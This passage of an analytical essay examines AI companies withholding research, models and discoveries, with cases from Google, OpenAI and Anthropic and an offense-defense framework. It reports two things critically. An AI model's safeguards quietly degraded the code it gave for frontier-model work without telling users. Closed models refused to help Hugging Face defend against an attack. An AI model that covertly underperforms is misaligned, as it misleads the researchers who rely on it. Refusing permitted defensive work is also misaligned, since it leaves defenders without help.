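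In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a review of "sensitive topics" to its usual checks on research papers. Staff had to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. The sensitive topics also included the oil industry, China, Israel, location data and systems that recommend content. Some of these subjects carry risks for the public, since software that infers someone's politics from a photograph could help a repressive government. Google justified the review on an internal page by saying that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

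That explanation covers both harm to the public and harm to Google's reputation, but the cases Reuters described are more about reputation. In at least three of them, managers asked authors not to present Google's technology negatively. A manager reviewing a paper on content recommendation told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", which would not make dangerous information any safer.

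Google's best-known dispute of this kind became public a few weeks before the Reuters report. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington. The paper warned that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training data and produce fluent text without understanding it. In November 2020 a manager asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

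Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google did not tell her, she would discuss a date for leaving. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but she says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before the deadline and that reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

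Dean's criticism that the paper left out relevant work may have had some merit, since authors often do this, but it was a weaker reason for making them withdraw it. Authors can add missing references, and the conference had its own reviewers to check for such gaps, who accepted the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature review. Gebru couldn't answer Google's reviewers because the company would not tell her who they were. Pichai later apologised for the way her departure had led some employees to question their place at Google. The paper appeared in March 2021.

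In December 2025 WIRED reported a similar complaint about OpenAI. Four people familiar with the matter said the company had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September, wrote in a parting message that the economic research team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

OpenAI rejected this account of its work. A spokesman said the team did rigorous analysis, including on where AI might cause disruption, and that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI should still discuss hard subjects. He added that it was not only a research institution and, as a company that puts AI into the world, should also work on solutions.

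Kwon has a point, because a company that publishes a forecast of mass unemployment will be asked what it plans to do about it. But governments can use a finding about job losses even when its publisher has no solution. The former OpenAI policy researcher quoted earlier complained that safety papers faced the same demand for solutions.

The allegation against OpenAI is harder to test than the one against Google, because it concerns a pattern of decisions rather than one paper that readers can judge. In September 2025, OpenAI published a large study of how people use ChatGPT, with Cunningham among its authors, so the company had not stopped all economic research. Outside economists can measure the effects of AI on employment, but OpenAI has records of what hundreds of millions of people ask its models to do, and nobody else can repeat a study based on those records.

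### What customers may not research

In June 2026 Anthropic restricted its customers' research by building safeguards into Claude Fable 5 that reduced the model's help with building frontier language models. Users got no notice when this happened. Critics objected, and within days Anthropic decided to make the safeguards visible.

Quietly reduced help can spoil research in a way that a refusal can't. Suppose a university team asks Fable 5 to code two training methods so that the team can compare them. Only the first triggers the safeguard, because it resembles the methods that large companies use. That method then performs badly because its code is poor, and the team publishes a false result.

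Secrecy has one advantage, because a person who can see when a safeguard applies can reword the request until it no longer does. This matters a good deal when the person wants help with a biological weapon and has few other ways to get it, but much less for a rival AI company, whose engineers can check the code and have their own models. Secret safeguards are most likely to mislead small teams and academics, including those who build models to study their safety.

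The restriction also applied only to customers. By then Claude was writing most of the new code in Anthropic's own systems. If AI help with building frontier models is dangerous because it speeds up progress, Anthropic's own use of it is the largest case. Anthropic did not restrict that use until the 14-day wait in November, and then only for new models. A company protecting its lead would withhold this help from customers while using it freely itself, even if it also had safety in mind.

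Making the safeguard visible addresses the complaint about deception, but companies still have to decide which research should trigger it. Fine-tuning a small model on medical questions uses many of the same techniques as training a frontier model, and the clearest difference is scale. A limit based on computing power would be easier to explain than one based on the subject of the request, although the model would often have to rely on what users say about how much they are using.

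### What makes a restriction defensible

Outsiders can't judge a restriction, and staff can't reliably follow it, unless they know what it covers. Anthropic's 14-day wait can be stated in a sentence, though its boundary is unclear. OpenAI says it has limited recurrent depth but has not said what maximum it would allow. If a precise description would help rivals or attackers, a company can still name the general category and say who decides which projects fall into it.

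The company should also give a reason that fits the scope of the restriction. If the reason is danger to the public, the restriction should apply equally to findings that flatter the company and findings that embarrass it, so this reason can't justify an instruction to adopt a positive tone. A company that restricts research for commercial reasons can say so openly, as OpenAI did when it cited competition for withholding details of GPT-4. Readers can then take those reasons into account when they judge the results.

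An end condition is the date when a restriction lapses or the evidence that would lift it. For the 14-day wait, it is a date. For recurrent depth, it could be a demonstrated way to read the model's internal numbers. Some restrictions should last indefinitely. A promise never to build a certain weapon, for example, would lose much of its value if it expired after five years. For those restrictions, the company can commit to a procedure for changing the rule that includes notice and a published argument. Google published an argument in 2025, but only after it had removed the pledge.

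People affected by a restriction need a way to appeal to someone who didn't impose it. Gebru asked who had objected to her paper and why, and an author needs at least that much to reply. Users of Fable 5 could not have appealed against a safeguard they couldn't see, and it took public criticism to change it. A reviewer bound to secrecy could read a withheld paper, or check whether a safeguard had blocked a harmless project, without making the research public. The reviewer could also settle doubtful cases under the 14-day wait, where a researcher calls a project safety work and a colleague thinks it will make the next model stronger.

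## Who decides what happens to discoveries made by unreleased models?

A scientist who uses a publicly available model to make a discovery decides whether to publish it. In 2026 AI companies began to make important discoveries, mostly in mathematics, with models they kept for internal use. In these cases the company chooses which problems to try, which answers to announce, and when and in what form to release them.

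Outsiders can check a finished proof without access to the model that wrote it, but they can't repeat the search that produced it, and they learn about failed attempts only if the company reports them. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI tried several ways of publishing results from unreleased models, and mathematicians or physicists objected to nearly all of them.

### The Navier-Stokes proof

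On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about their research, and of copying an unusual approach they had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had any access to their work. But it said it had put its model to work on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, Hindustan Times reported. Outsiders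 can't settle the dispute without access to the model and the records of the run.

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint declaration, which signatory Terence Tao posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argued that solving a famous problem matters mainly as a sign that people understand something new. Mathematicians build that understanding slowly, by discussing a proof, simplifying it and connecting it to earlier ideas. The medallists complained that companies often announced solutions too hurriedly to write them up properly or credit earlier work. They proposed no specific rules. Nearly 8,000 people had signed by 22 September.

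Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects whole communities may have to interpret AI proofs in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the mathematicians who wrote those pages understood their own parts and could answer questions about them.

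OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The check establishes that the theorem is true as written in Lean, but not that the accompanying paper contains the same argument. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Navier-Stokes paper and the Lean code don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

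Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't undermine the result. But a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no computer has checked. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two distinct proofs, in which case the one in the paper still needs its own check.

### The advisory group

OpenAI responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead created an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with support from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members are unpaid. AGMAI publishes its recommendations but has no power over any company's decisions.

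Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration, also joined the group. He expected AI companies to use the group's statements for publicity and knew that they could ignore its advice. But Hairer (2026) explained in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that mathematicians could hardly complain about how companies publish while refusing to tell them how to do better.

AGMAI's first task was urgent because OpenAI had announced that its model had produced many more results, without giving details. A doctoral student could spend a year on a problem the model had already solved. The group received more than 600 replies when it asked mathematicians for their views. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The group feared a two-tier system in which companies get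 ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express.

For companies that continue anyway, and whose staff don't understand the proofs, the group recommended that they:

- release significant results as soon as possible, in an archive that no AI company controls
- search for earlier work that contains the same ideas, and cite it
- produce readable papers and say whether a computer has checked each proof
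- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost
- explain how they chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve
- pay for the work of understanding the results, through existing non-profit institutions that decide how to spend the money

The number of failures matters because a company that publishes only successes makes its model look more reliable than it is. The prompts and the history of each problem could also help settle disputes like Buckmaster's.

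### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. Its internal model had worked on about 4,000 problems, usually from a single prompt, and averaged about three hours of computing per solution, according to thezvi (2026).

One manuscript improved the known limit on how quickly a computer can multiply two matrices (tables of numbers). For very large matrices, the number of steps grows roughly as the size raised to some power. The model proved that this power is at most 2.25, down from the previous record of about 2.37, so doubling the size multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. A practical version would be very valuable to AI companies, because their models spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication, and a company that found one could keep it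 secret.

OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, but the company followed only part of it. It disclosed how many problems it had tried, but summarised the model's reasoning for only ten results. It put the papers in its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although AGMAI had asked for an archive that no AI company controlled. It also rejected the request to stop testing internal models on mathematics, arguing that these tests help it develop tools for mathematicians and other scientists sooner.

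Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in Information Age (2026) that within days OpenAI withdrew three papers because of an elementary error and amended several others whose mistakes invalidated their results. OpenAI then had Lean versions of about 300 of the main results, none of them from the three withdrawn papers. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, and thezvi argues that many mathematicians would love to find more mistakes, but mistakes are hard to find in papers that even specialists can't follow. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

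Two days after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It called the release a demonstration of power and accused OpenAI of using AGMAI's name while ignoring AGMAI's central request. According to The Indian Express, the association had 752 members, and it later passed 1,000. Some members use AI for research but not for writing, while others refuse to use it for any research, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* (2026).

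A boycott by mathematicians could hurt OpenAI, because its model can find proofs without them but the company needs them to explain what the proofs mean. The boycott would have to be nearly universal, though, since a handful of willing experts can explain any one result. OpenAI found such experts for its next release.

### Shepherds

On 26 October OpenAI announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the model's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who each organise a group of specialists to work out what a result means and explain it to others. OpenAI released each of the three results differently, on these experts' advice.

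| Result | What OpenAI published at first | Who explains it |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in harmonic analysis that also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a needle | The manuscript | Any researcher who wants to |
| A disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that some problems are too hard to solve quickly | The manuscript | A group that includes the scientists who proposed the hypothesis |
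| Proofs that several theories of particle physics, including Yang-Mills theory, are mathematically sound | Only a description | A committee of five physicists, who also decided when to publish the proofs |

OpenAI does not seek academic credit for the discoveries. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, members of the groups get credit for what they write, and they must make sure the results credit everyone whose ideas the model used. Getting credit gives experts a reason to take part, but they also take on the work of crediting others, which AGMAI had asked companies to do themselves before release.

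### The Yang-Mills proof

Physicists use Yang-Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem about it is to prove that the theory has a sound mathematical foundation and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's result concerned only the first part.

OpenAI's model produced its proof on 9 September, according to a company statement that Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). Because the proof was so long and complex, OpenAI waited for a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The Lean version was ready on 16 October, and OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, but the 1,147-page manuscript went only to a committee led by the physicist David Gross.

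The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before distributing it. Its members later explained that OpenAI had brought them an important claim they had not expected or requested, and that they felt responsible for checking it. Their concern was reasonable after the withdrawals earlier that month and the mismatch in the Navier-Stokes paper. A wrong proof of this importance could also occupy many physicists for months.

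On 10 November the five said they were satisfied that the model had proved existence, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but continued to withhold the manuscript, which they did not claim to understand fully. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit pointed out that publishing the code made the secrecy pointless, because within hours other groups were using AI to derive similar explanations from it. By 26 November the committee had released the manuscript too, acknowledging the controversy over its decision.

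The delay did the most harm after the announcement. Few outsiders knew about the proof for the first seven weeks, but for the next month anyone could read OpenAI's description of it and almost nobody could check whether it was accurate. OpenAI had said that the work included a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of the known elementary particles. When the manuscript appeared, Woit found no Higgs field in it, though the Standard Model uses that field to explain how many particles get their mass. He called OpenAI's description fraudulent in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. A reader of his blog compared the arrangement to an archive that posts the titles and summaries of extraordinary papers but withholds the papers.

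Woit also disputes that the work answers the existence part of the Millennium problem. The official problem statement requires a proof to establish certain properties of the limiting theory as well as its existence. He thinks OpenAI's proof doesn't do this, whereas the committee judged that it does. Lean can't resolve this, because the disagreement is about whether the theorem in the code is the one the problem asks for.

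Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, who wrote the official statement, were in groups that disagreed about the release. Jaffe sat on the committee, while Witten belongs to AGMAI, which called for immediate publication. Witten described the proof as a "very important milestone" but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work.

### Too early and too late

Critics objected that the 722 manuscripts came out before anyone could explain them and that the Yang-Mills proof did not come out soon enough. A company can address both complaints by publishing the raw manuscript on the day it announces a result, clearly marking what nobody has checked, and paying for the slower work of explanation. Critics could then test the announcement at once, and other researchers would know not to rely on the result yet. OpenAI came close to this with the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

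Mathematicians disagree more about whether to work with companies at all. The Association for Human Mathematics wants them to withdraw, and Woit wanted the Yang-Mills committee to publish everything and disband. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, recommends lasting partnerships with companies, guided by mathematicians. It also recommends using computer-checked proofs to supplement ordinary mathematical practice, with subject experts guiding the work.

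None of these proposals gives outsiders the final say. OpenAI let the five physicists decide when to publish, but it chose to offer them that role and wrote the announcement itself. A shepherd controls only the results a company chooses to hand over.

### When the result itself can do harm

The Navier-Stokes and Yang-Mills proofs had no obvious harmful use, so misuse was no reason to withhold them. Anthropic had to consider that risk in July 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures. These signatures prove that a message or software really comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers.

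The attack, which Anthropic described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* on 28 July, effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For example, a key that was supposed to take 2^128 steps to break would take 2^64, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before the model found the attack in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000.

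HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com. Nobody had yet deployed the scheme, so attackers who read the announcement had no systems to break into. The announcement also warned everyone who might have adopted it. If banks had already been using HAWK, the announcement could have exposed them until they replaced it, and Anthropic would have had a strong reason to warn them privately first.

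The HAWK result was also easier for outsiders to use. HAWK's designers could act as soon as they knew the attack worked, but mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, which can take years to work out after a computer has confirmed it.

Some mathematical results may affect security, which would make them more like HAWK than Navier-Stokes. Encryption depends on certain problems being slow to solve, and the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis reopens questions about how quickly computers can solve hard problems. A shepherd who specialises in the theory may not think about how an attacker could use the result, so a company would also need a security expert to read such a manuscript before publication.

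AGMAI's main request is that companies try advanced problems only on models that other scientists can also use. The same overlap complicates this, because a model that is good at mathematics may also be good at breaking codes, as Mythos Preview was. Anthropic had limited that model to vetted organisations because of its hacking abilities. A company could also give vetted mathematicians access under the same conditions, which would let them reproduce results and choose their own problems, but the company would still decide who got access.

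In *Getting Access*, Woit reports hearing that a small group of American theoretical physicists was seeking preferred access to models and computing power from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He also heard that some participants at a recent workshop had wanted sessions without anyone connected to those companies, because they feared the companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models than the participants could use.

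## Does withholding AI research and models reduce misuse?

Withholding a paper or model reduces misuse if attackers could have used it, would not soon have got the same thing elsewhere, and would have gained more from it than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, split this judgement into factors that researchers can check separately. They count only deliberate misuse and protection against it, and leave out other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and the public's ability to see what laboratories are working on, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

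### What attackers gain from publication

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have gained the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves, if they have the expertise and equipment, or learn it from other attackers. Researchers often also argue that a rival will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude that argument because everyone in a field could use it to excuse publishing the same harmful paper. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

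Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without a large investment and skills that the paper doesn't teach. Work intended for defence can help attackers too, since they can use a description of how a detector works to avoid it.

Among people who might misuse AI research, those of middling ability gain the most from its publication. A fraud gang without programmers can't use a paper on training methods, and a state with excellent laboratories may already have the result. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between them the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls within it depends on what a company publishes. A paper's central idea helps very capable groups that were already close to finding it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones can write their own from the paper. Weights help people who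 could run a model but can't afford to train one. Publishing a paper but withholding the weights therefore does more to prevent misuse by small criminal groups than by states.

### What defenders gain from publication

Publication helps defenders less if they already have the knowledge or at least know of the danger. A warning is more useful in a field with many hidden weaknesses than for a technology with one obvious misuse. If a publication tells defenders something new, its value depends on how many more people start looking for a fix, whether an effective fix exists and how easily it spreads.

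Disclosing software flaws tends to help defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers could probably find the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret would not help for long.

The case for publishing security flaws is weaker when they are hard to fix, as with locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The case for publishing is weaker still for nuclear research, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

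### Why AI differs from software flaws

In 2019, people on both sides of the argument about releasing language models borrowed from computer security. OpenAI used that field's term "responsible disclosure" to describe its staged release of GPT-2. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, also drew on computer security to justify publishing his team's model at once, arguing that researchers need access to dangerous tools to guard against them.

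Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison is misleading because AI can imitate people, and its misuse often exploits social habits instead of code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They relied on the habit of recognising people by their voices, which no software patch can fix. People could learn to distrust telephone calls, but they would then distrust genuine ones too.

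Detecting AI output automatically solves only part of the problem. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to develop a detector for it. When the team discarded the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Even a detector that works may be impractical. To catch faked voices, a telephone company might have to monitor ordinary calls, pay for the computing and deal with many false alarms.

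Defenders may also learn less from publication than attackers do. Defenders are often large technology companies whose many AI researchers would probably have found the result themselves, whereas most criminals would not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research does.

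This argument holds up well for impersonation and for biology, where some viruses still have no vaccine. It fits hacking less well, because the attacks that made Anthropic restrict Mythos use software flaws, which programmers can patch. But unlike publishing a single flaw, releasing a model that finds and exploits flaws lets users keep finding more while defenders are still repairing the first. So a head start for defenders makes sense, though permanent secrecy would be hard to justify.

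### The case against relying on secrecy

Computer security experts have argued for decades against "security by obscurity", or protecting a system by hiding how it works. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the argument to AI. They trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy stole the system.

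Hall and colleagues object to secrecy as the main defence because it gives the owner a false sense of security and keeps out people who would have found mistakes. They accept that hiding a well-built system makes an attacker's work harder. But a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it, and publication teaches other designers to avoid the flaw. They don't call for publishing every detail or publishing immediately. The usual practice in computer security is to tell the developer first and the public after a delay for repairs.

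The objection is strongest against secrecy about a company's own safeguards. Attackers can probe a chatbot's misuse filters by sending it requests, so hiding how the filters work delays them only a little and loses the company helpful criticism. The objection is much weaker against secrecy about a method that makes a virus more infectious. Kerckhoffs was writing about protective systems, which their designers can improve after criticism, and nobody can redesign the human body. Hall and colleagues also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly.

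A second reply is that restrictions on models can leave defenders without help. When Hugging Face came under attack in 2026, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). It defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. This is a real drawback of filters that can't distinguish defenders from attackers, but it doesn't establish that open release helps defenders more overall. Attackers can download GLM too, and a trusted access programme that had vetted Hugging Face beforehand could have met the same need.

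### A worked example

The value of withholding research or a model depends heavily on how long it stays secret and who ends the secrecy. Suppose that each month, publishing a method would enable misuse that causes 10 units of harm, on an arbitrary scale, and give defenders and scientists 4 units of benefit. Withholding the method would prevent the harm but give up the benefit, for a net gain of 6 units a month.

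Now suppose that somebody else rediscovers the method after six months.

| Who rediscovers it | Length of the hold | First 6 months | Remaining months | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team that publishes it | 12 months | 6 × 6 = 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Only attackers | 12 months | 6 × 6 = 36 | 6 × −4 = −24 | 12 |
| Only attackers | 18 months | 6 × 6 = 36 | 12 × −4 = −48 | −12 |

If another team publishes the method, attackers and defenders both get it, so the gain stays at 36 however long the company keeps withholding it. If only attackers rediscover it, the misuse begins anyway and the company is withholding the method only from defenders, who lose 4 units of benefit a month. By month 15 these losses have cancelled the whole gain. In general, when only attackers rediscover the method, the total gain is the monthly misuse times the months before rediscovery, minus the monthly benefit to defenders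 times the months the method is withheld. Here that is 10 × 6 − 4 × 15 = 0.

The company would ideally publish in month six, but attackers don't announce what they have found, so it has to estimate the chance that they already have the method. Another month of secrecy gains 6 units if they don't and loses 4 if they do, so waiting is worthwhile until the company thinks the chance has reached 60%. It would need to update the estimate regularly by looking for signs such as attacks that resemble what the method makes possible.

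The case for withholding depends heavily on the size of the harm. If misuse did 1,000 units of harm a month instead of 10, and someone rediscovered the work undetected after six months, withholding it would not become a mistake until 125 years had passed. This is why a company can reasonably withhold a recipe for a pandemic virus indefinitely, but not an ordinary hacking technique.

The company can also warn a few trusted defenders privately instead of staying silent or publishing. Suppose these defenders obtain 3 of the 4 units of benefit each month and leak nothing. The company then gains 9 units a month before rediscovery and loses 1 a month afterwards. The 18-month hold, which lost 12 units without the warnings, gains 42 with them.

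The example leaves out repairs. If publication let defenders close a weakness within a month, misuse after publication would total 10 units. If publication were instead delayed by 12 months and only attackers rediscovered the weakness, six months in, misuse during the delay would total 60 units. People in the computer security tradition assume quick repairs like these, while Shevlane and Dafoe have in mind weaknesses that nobody can close quickly. Much of their disagreement stems from this difference.

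### The least cautious company decides

The calculation assumes that one company makes the decision, but several companies often make similar discoveries at about the same time. If each decides for itself whether a result is safe to publish, the result becomes public as soon as one decides that it is. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if no one is reckless, because honest people sometimes misjudge a risk, and a single company's mistake can make the result public.

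Suppose ten companies each have a result that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If one company adopts a strict rule and never publishes such results, the chance falls only to about 61%. If five companies adopt the rule, it falls to 41%.

These figures exaggerate the problem in one respect, because they assume that companies judge independently. Companies read the same evidence and hire from the same universities, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that at least one errs would be lower. But when they all make the same mistake, nobody withholds the result.

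A company can reduce the danger by asking others who have the same result before it publishes. If most of them think the result is too dangerous to publish, the company should doubt its own judgement. Bostrom and his colleagues go further and suggest that in such cases each actor should generally do what the group as a whole would choose. The consultation has to be private, and it works only among companies that trust each other not to exploit what they hear.

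One company's decision to withhold a result matters most when no one else has it. Students reproduced GPT-2 within months, but few developers can afford to train a frontier model, and the first to build one can keep its abilities from the public until others catch up.

This also explains why a company would find it hard to follow Shevlane and Dafoe's rule against using the excuse that others will publish. Dangerous results stay private if all companies follow the rule, but a company that follows it alone gives up the benefits of publication, and the public gains only the time before someone else publishes. In the worked example, that time was still worth 36 units.

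### How long a company's lead lasts

The best evidence on withholding models is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In November 2025, the International AI Safety Report put the gap at less than a year. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

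The gap in hacking is wider. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

All these figures depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may instead arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies whose copies may perform worse.

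The six months in the worked example are therefore realistic for a model. Releasing a model's weights is like rediscovering a result and publishing it, because attackers and defenders get the ability at the same time. The original company then loses nothing further by staying silent. A training method is different because a rival or a state could rediscover it and keep it secret.

Companies can lengthen their lead by making their models harder to copy. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by training on ChatGPT's answers, a practice called distillation, and the final training reportedly used only about $6 million of computing, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in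 November 2026 that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and that companies make copying harder by hiding their models' written reasoning. These measures, together with tighter controls on renting chips, could widen the Chinese lag from between three and six months to nine. Raschka's count, made after that forecast, shows no such widening so far.

Delaying a model's general release also gains more time than the length of the delay, because rivals can't start collecting its answers until it goes on sale.

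AI research methods leak mostly through people. A RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights describes many ways an adversary could obtain them, most of which involve people. Its main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few employees know the whole, which also makes research slower and more awkward. A company that hires a rival's engineer learns which approaches failed and why, even if the engineer takes no files. Mondaq's *AI And Trade Secret Protection*, a legal commentary, adds that AI tools make such transfers easier, since a former employee can describe a system from memory and have a model rebuild something close to it.

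AI may also let outsiders find a method without an insider's help. Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, said in a lecture published on 13 November 2026 that secrecy will be a less effective defence than before, according to a column on the Japanese site ITmedia. The column argues that competitors who automate research won't need to steal techniques, and claims that AI has already reached some unpublished scientific findings on its own. A Claude model found the attack on HAWK in days, which suggests how quickly this could happen.

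An attacker needs a strong model to rediscover a secret method quickly, and for now a few companies control the strongest models. But that protection lasts only until an open-weight model reaches the same level. The time needed to rediscover a method could then drop suddenly from years to days.

The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), observed that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions. By the same reasoning, a company that announces a dangerous result but withholds the details may still give away much of what it hoped to protect.

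### The precedent of public-key cryptography

Governments have previously tried to restrict the whole field of cryptography research. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that removed this need. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. The RSA algorithm, published in 1978, made the idea practical and allowed digital signatures.

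James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, described public-key cryptography in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a method much like RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997, but the secrecy gave it exclusive knowledge for only about six years. Researchers outside the agency then rediscovered the idea and published it, so the rest of the world benefited immediately.

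The United States had classified cryptography as a munition since 1954, under the same export rules as tanks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, disliked the new methods because they helped anyone hide secrets. Academics risked prosecution for sharing cryptographic work with foreigners, and companies had to sell weakened versions of their software abroad.

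The export restrictions on encryption failed gradually. Phil Zimmermann put a free encryption program, PGP, on the internet, and activists printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have provided strong encryption with a way in for law enforcement, and dropped it three years later after protests. In 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code is a form of speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, had sued after the government told him to register as an arms dealer before publishing an algorithm. The government lifted most of the restrictions on retail and open-source encryption in 2000.

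By the time the export limits on encryption ended, the weakened versions made to comply with them had spread, and they caused harm long afterward. In 2015 researchers showed that many browsers and websites still accepted export-era keys, which attackers could use to break connections that should have been secure.

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors would have predicted much of this. The research protected people far more than it helped attackers. The foreign states that most worried the NSA had their own cryptographers, so they were likely to discover the methods anyway. The defenders were banks, businesses and ordinary users, and many had no other way to get strong encryption.

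The encryption precedent is therefore a weak argument for publishing something like a recipe for a virus, where defenders gain much less. It is more relevant to what a company can hope to keep secret. An encryption algorithm is short enough to print on a T-shirt, and a training method may be almost as short. A frontier model is an enormous file that needs expensive hardware, so its weights are more likely to stay secret than the ideas behind it.

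### A warning without the details

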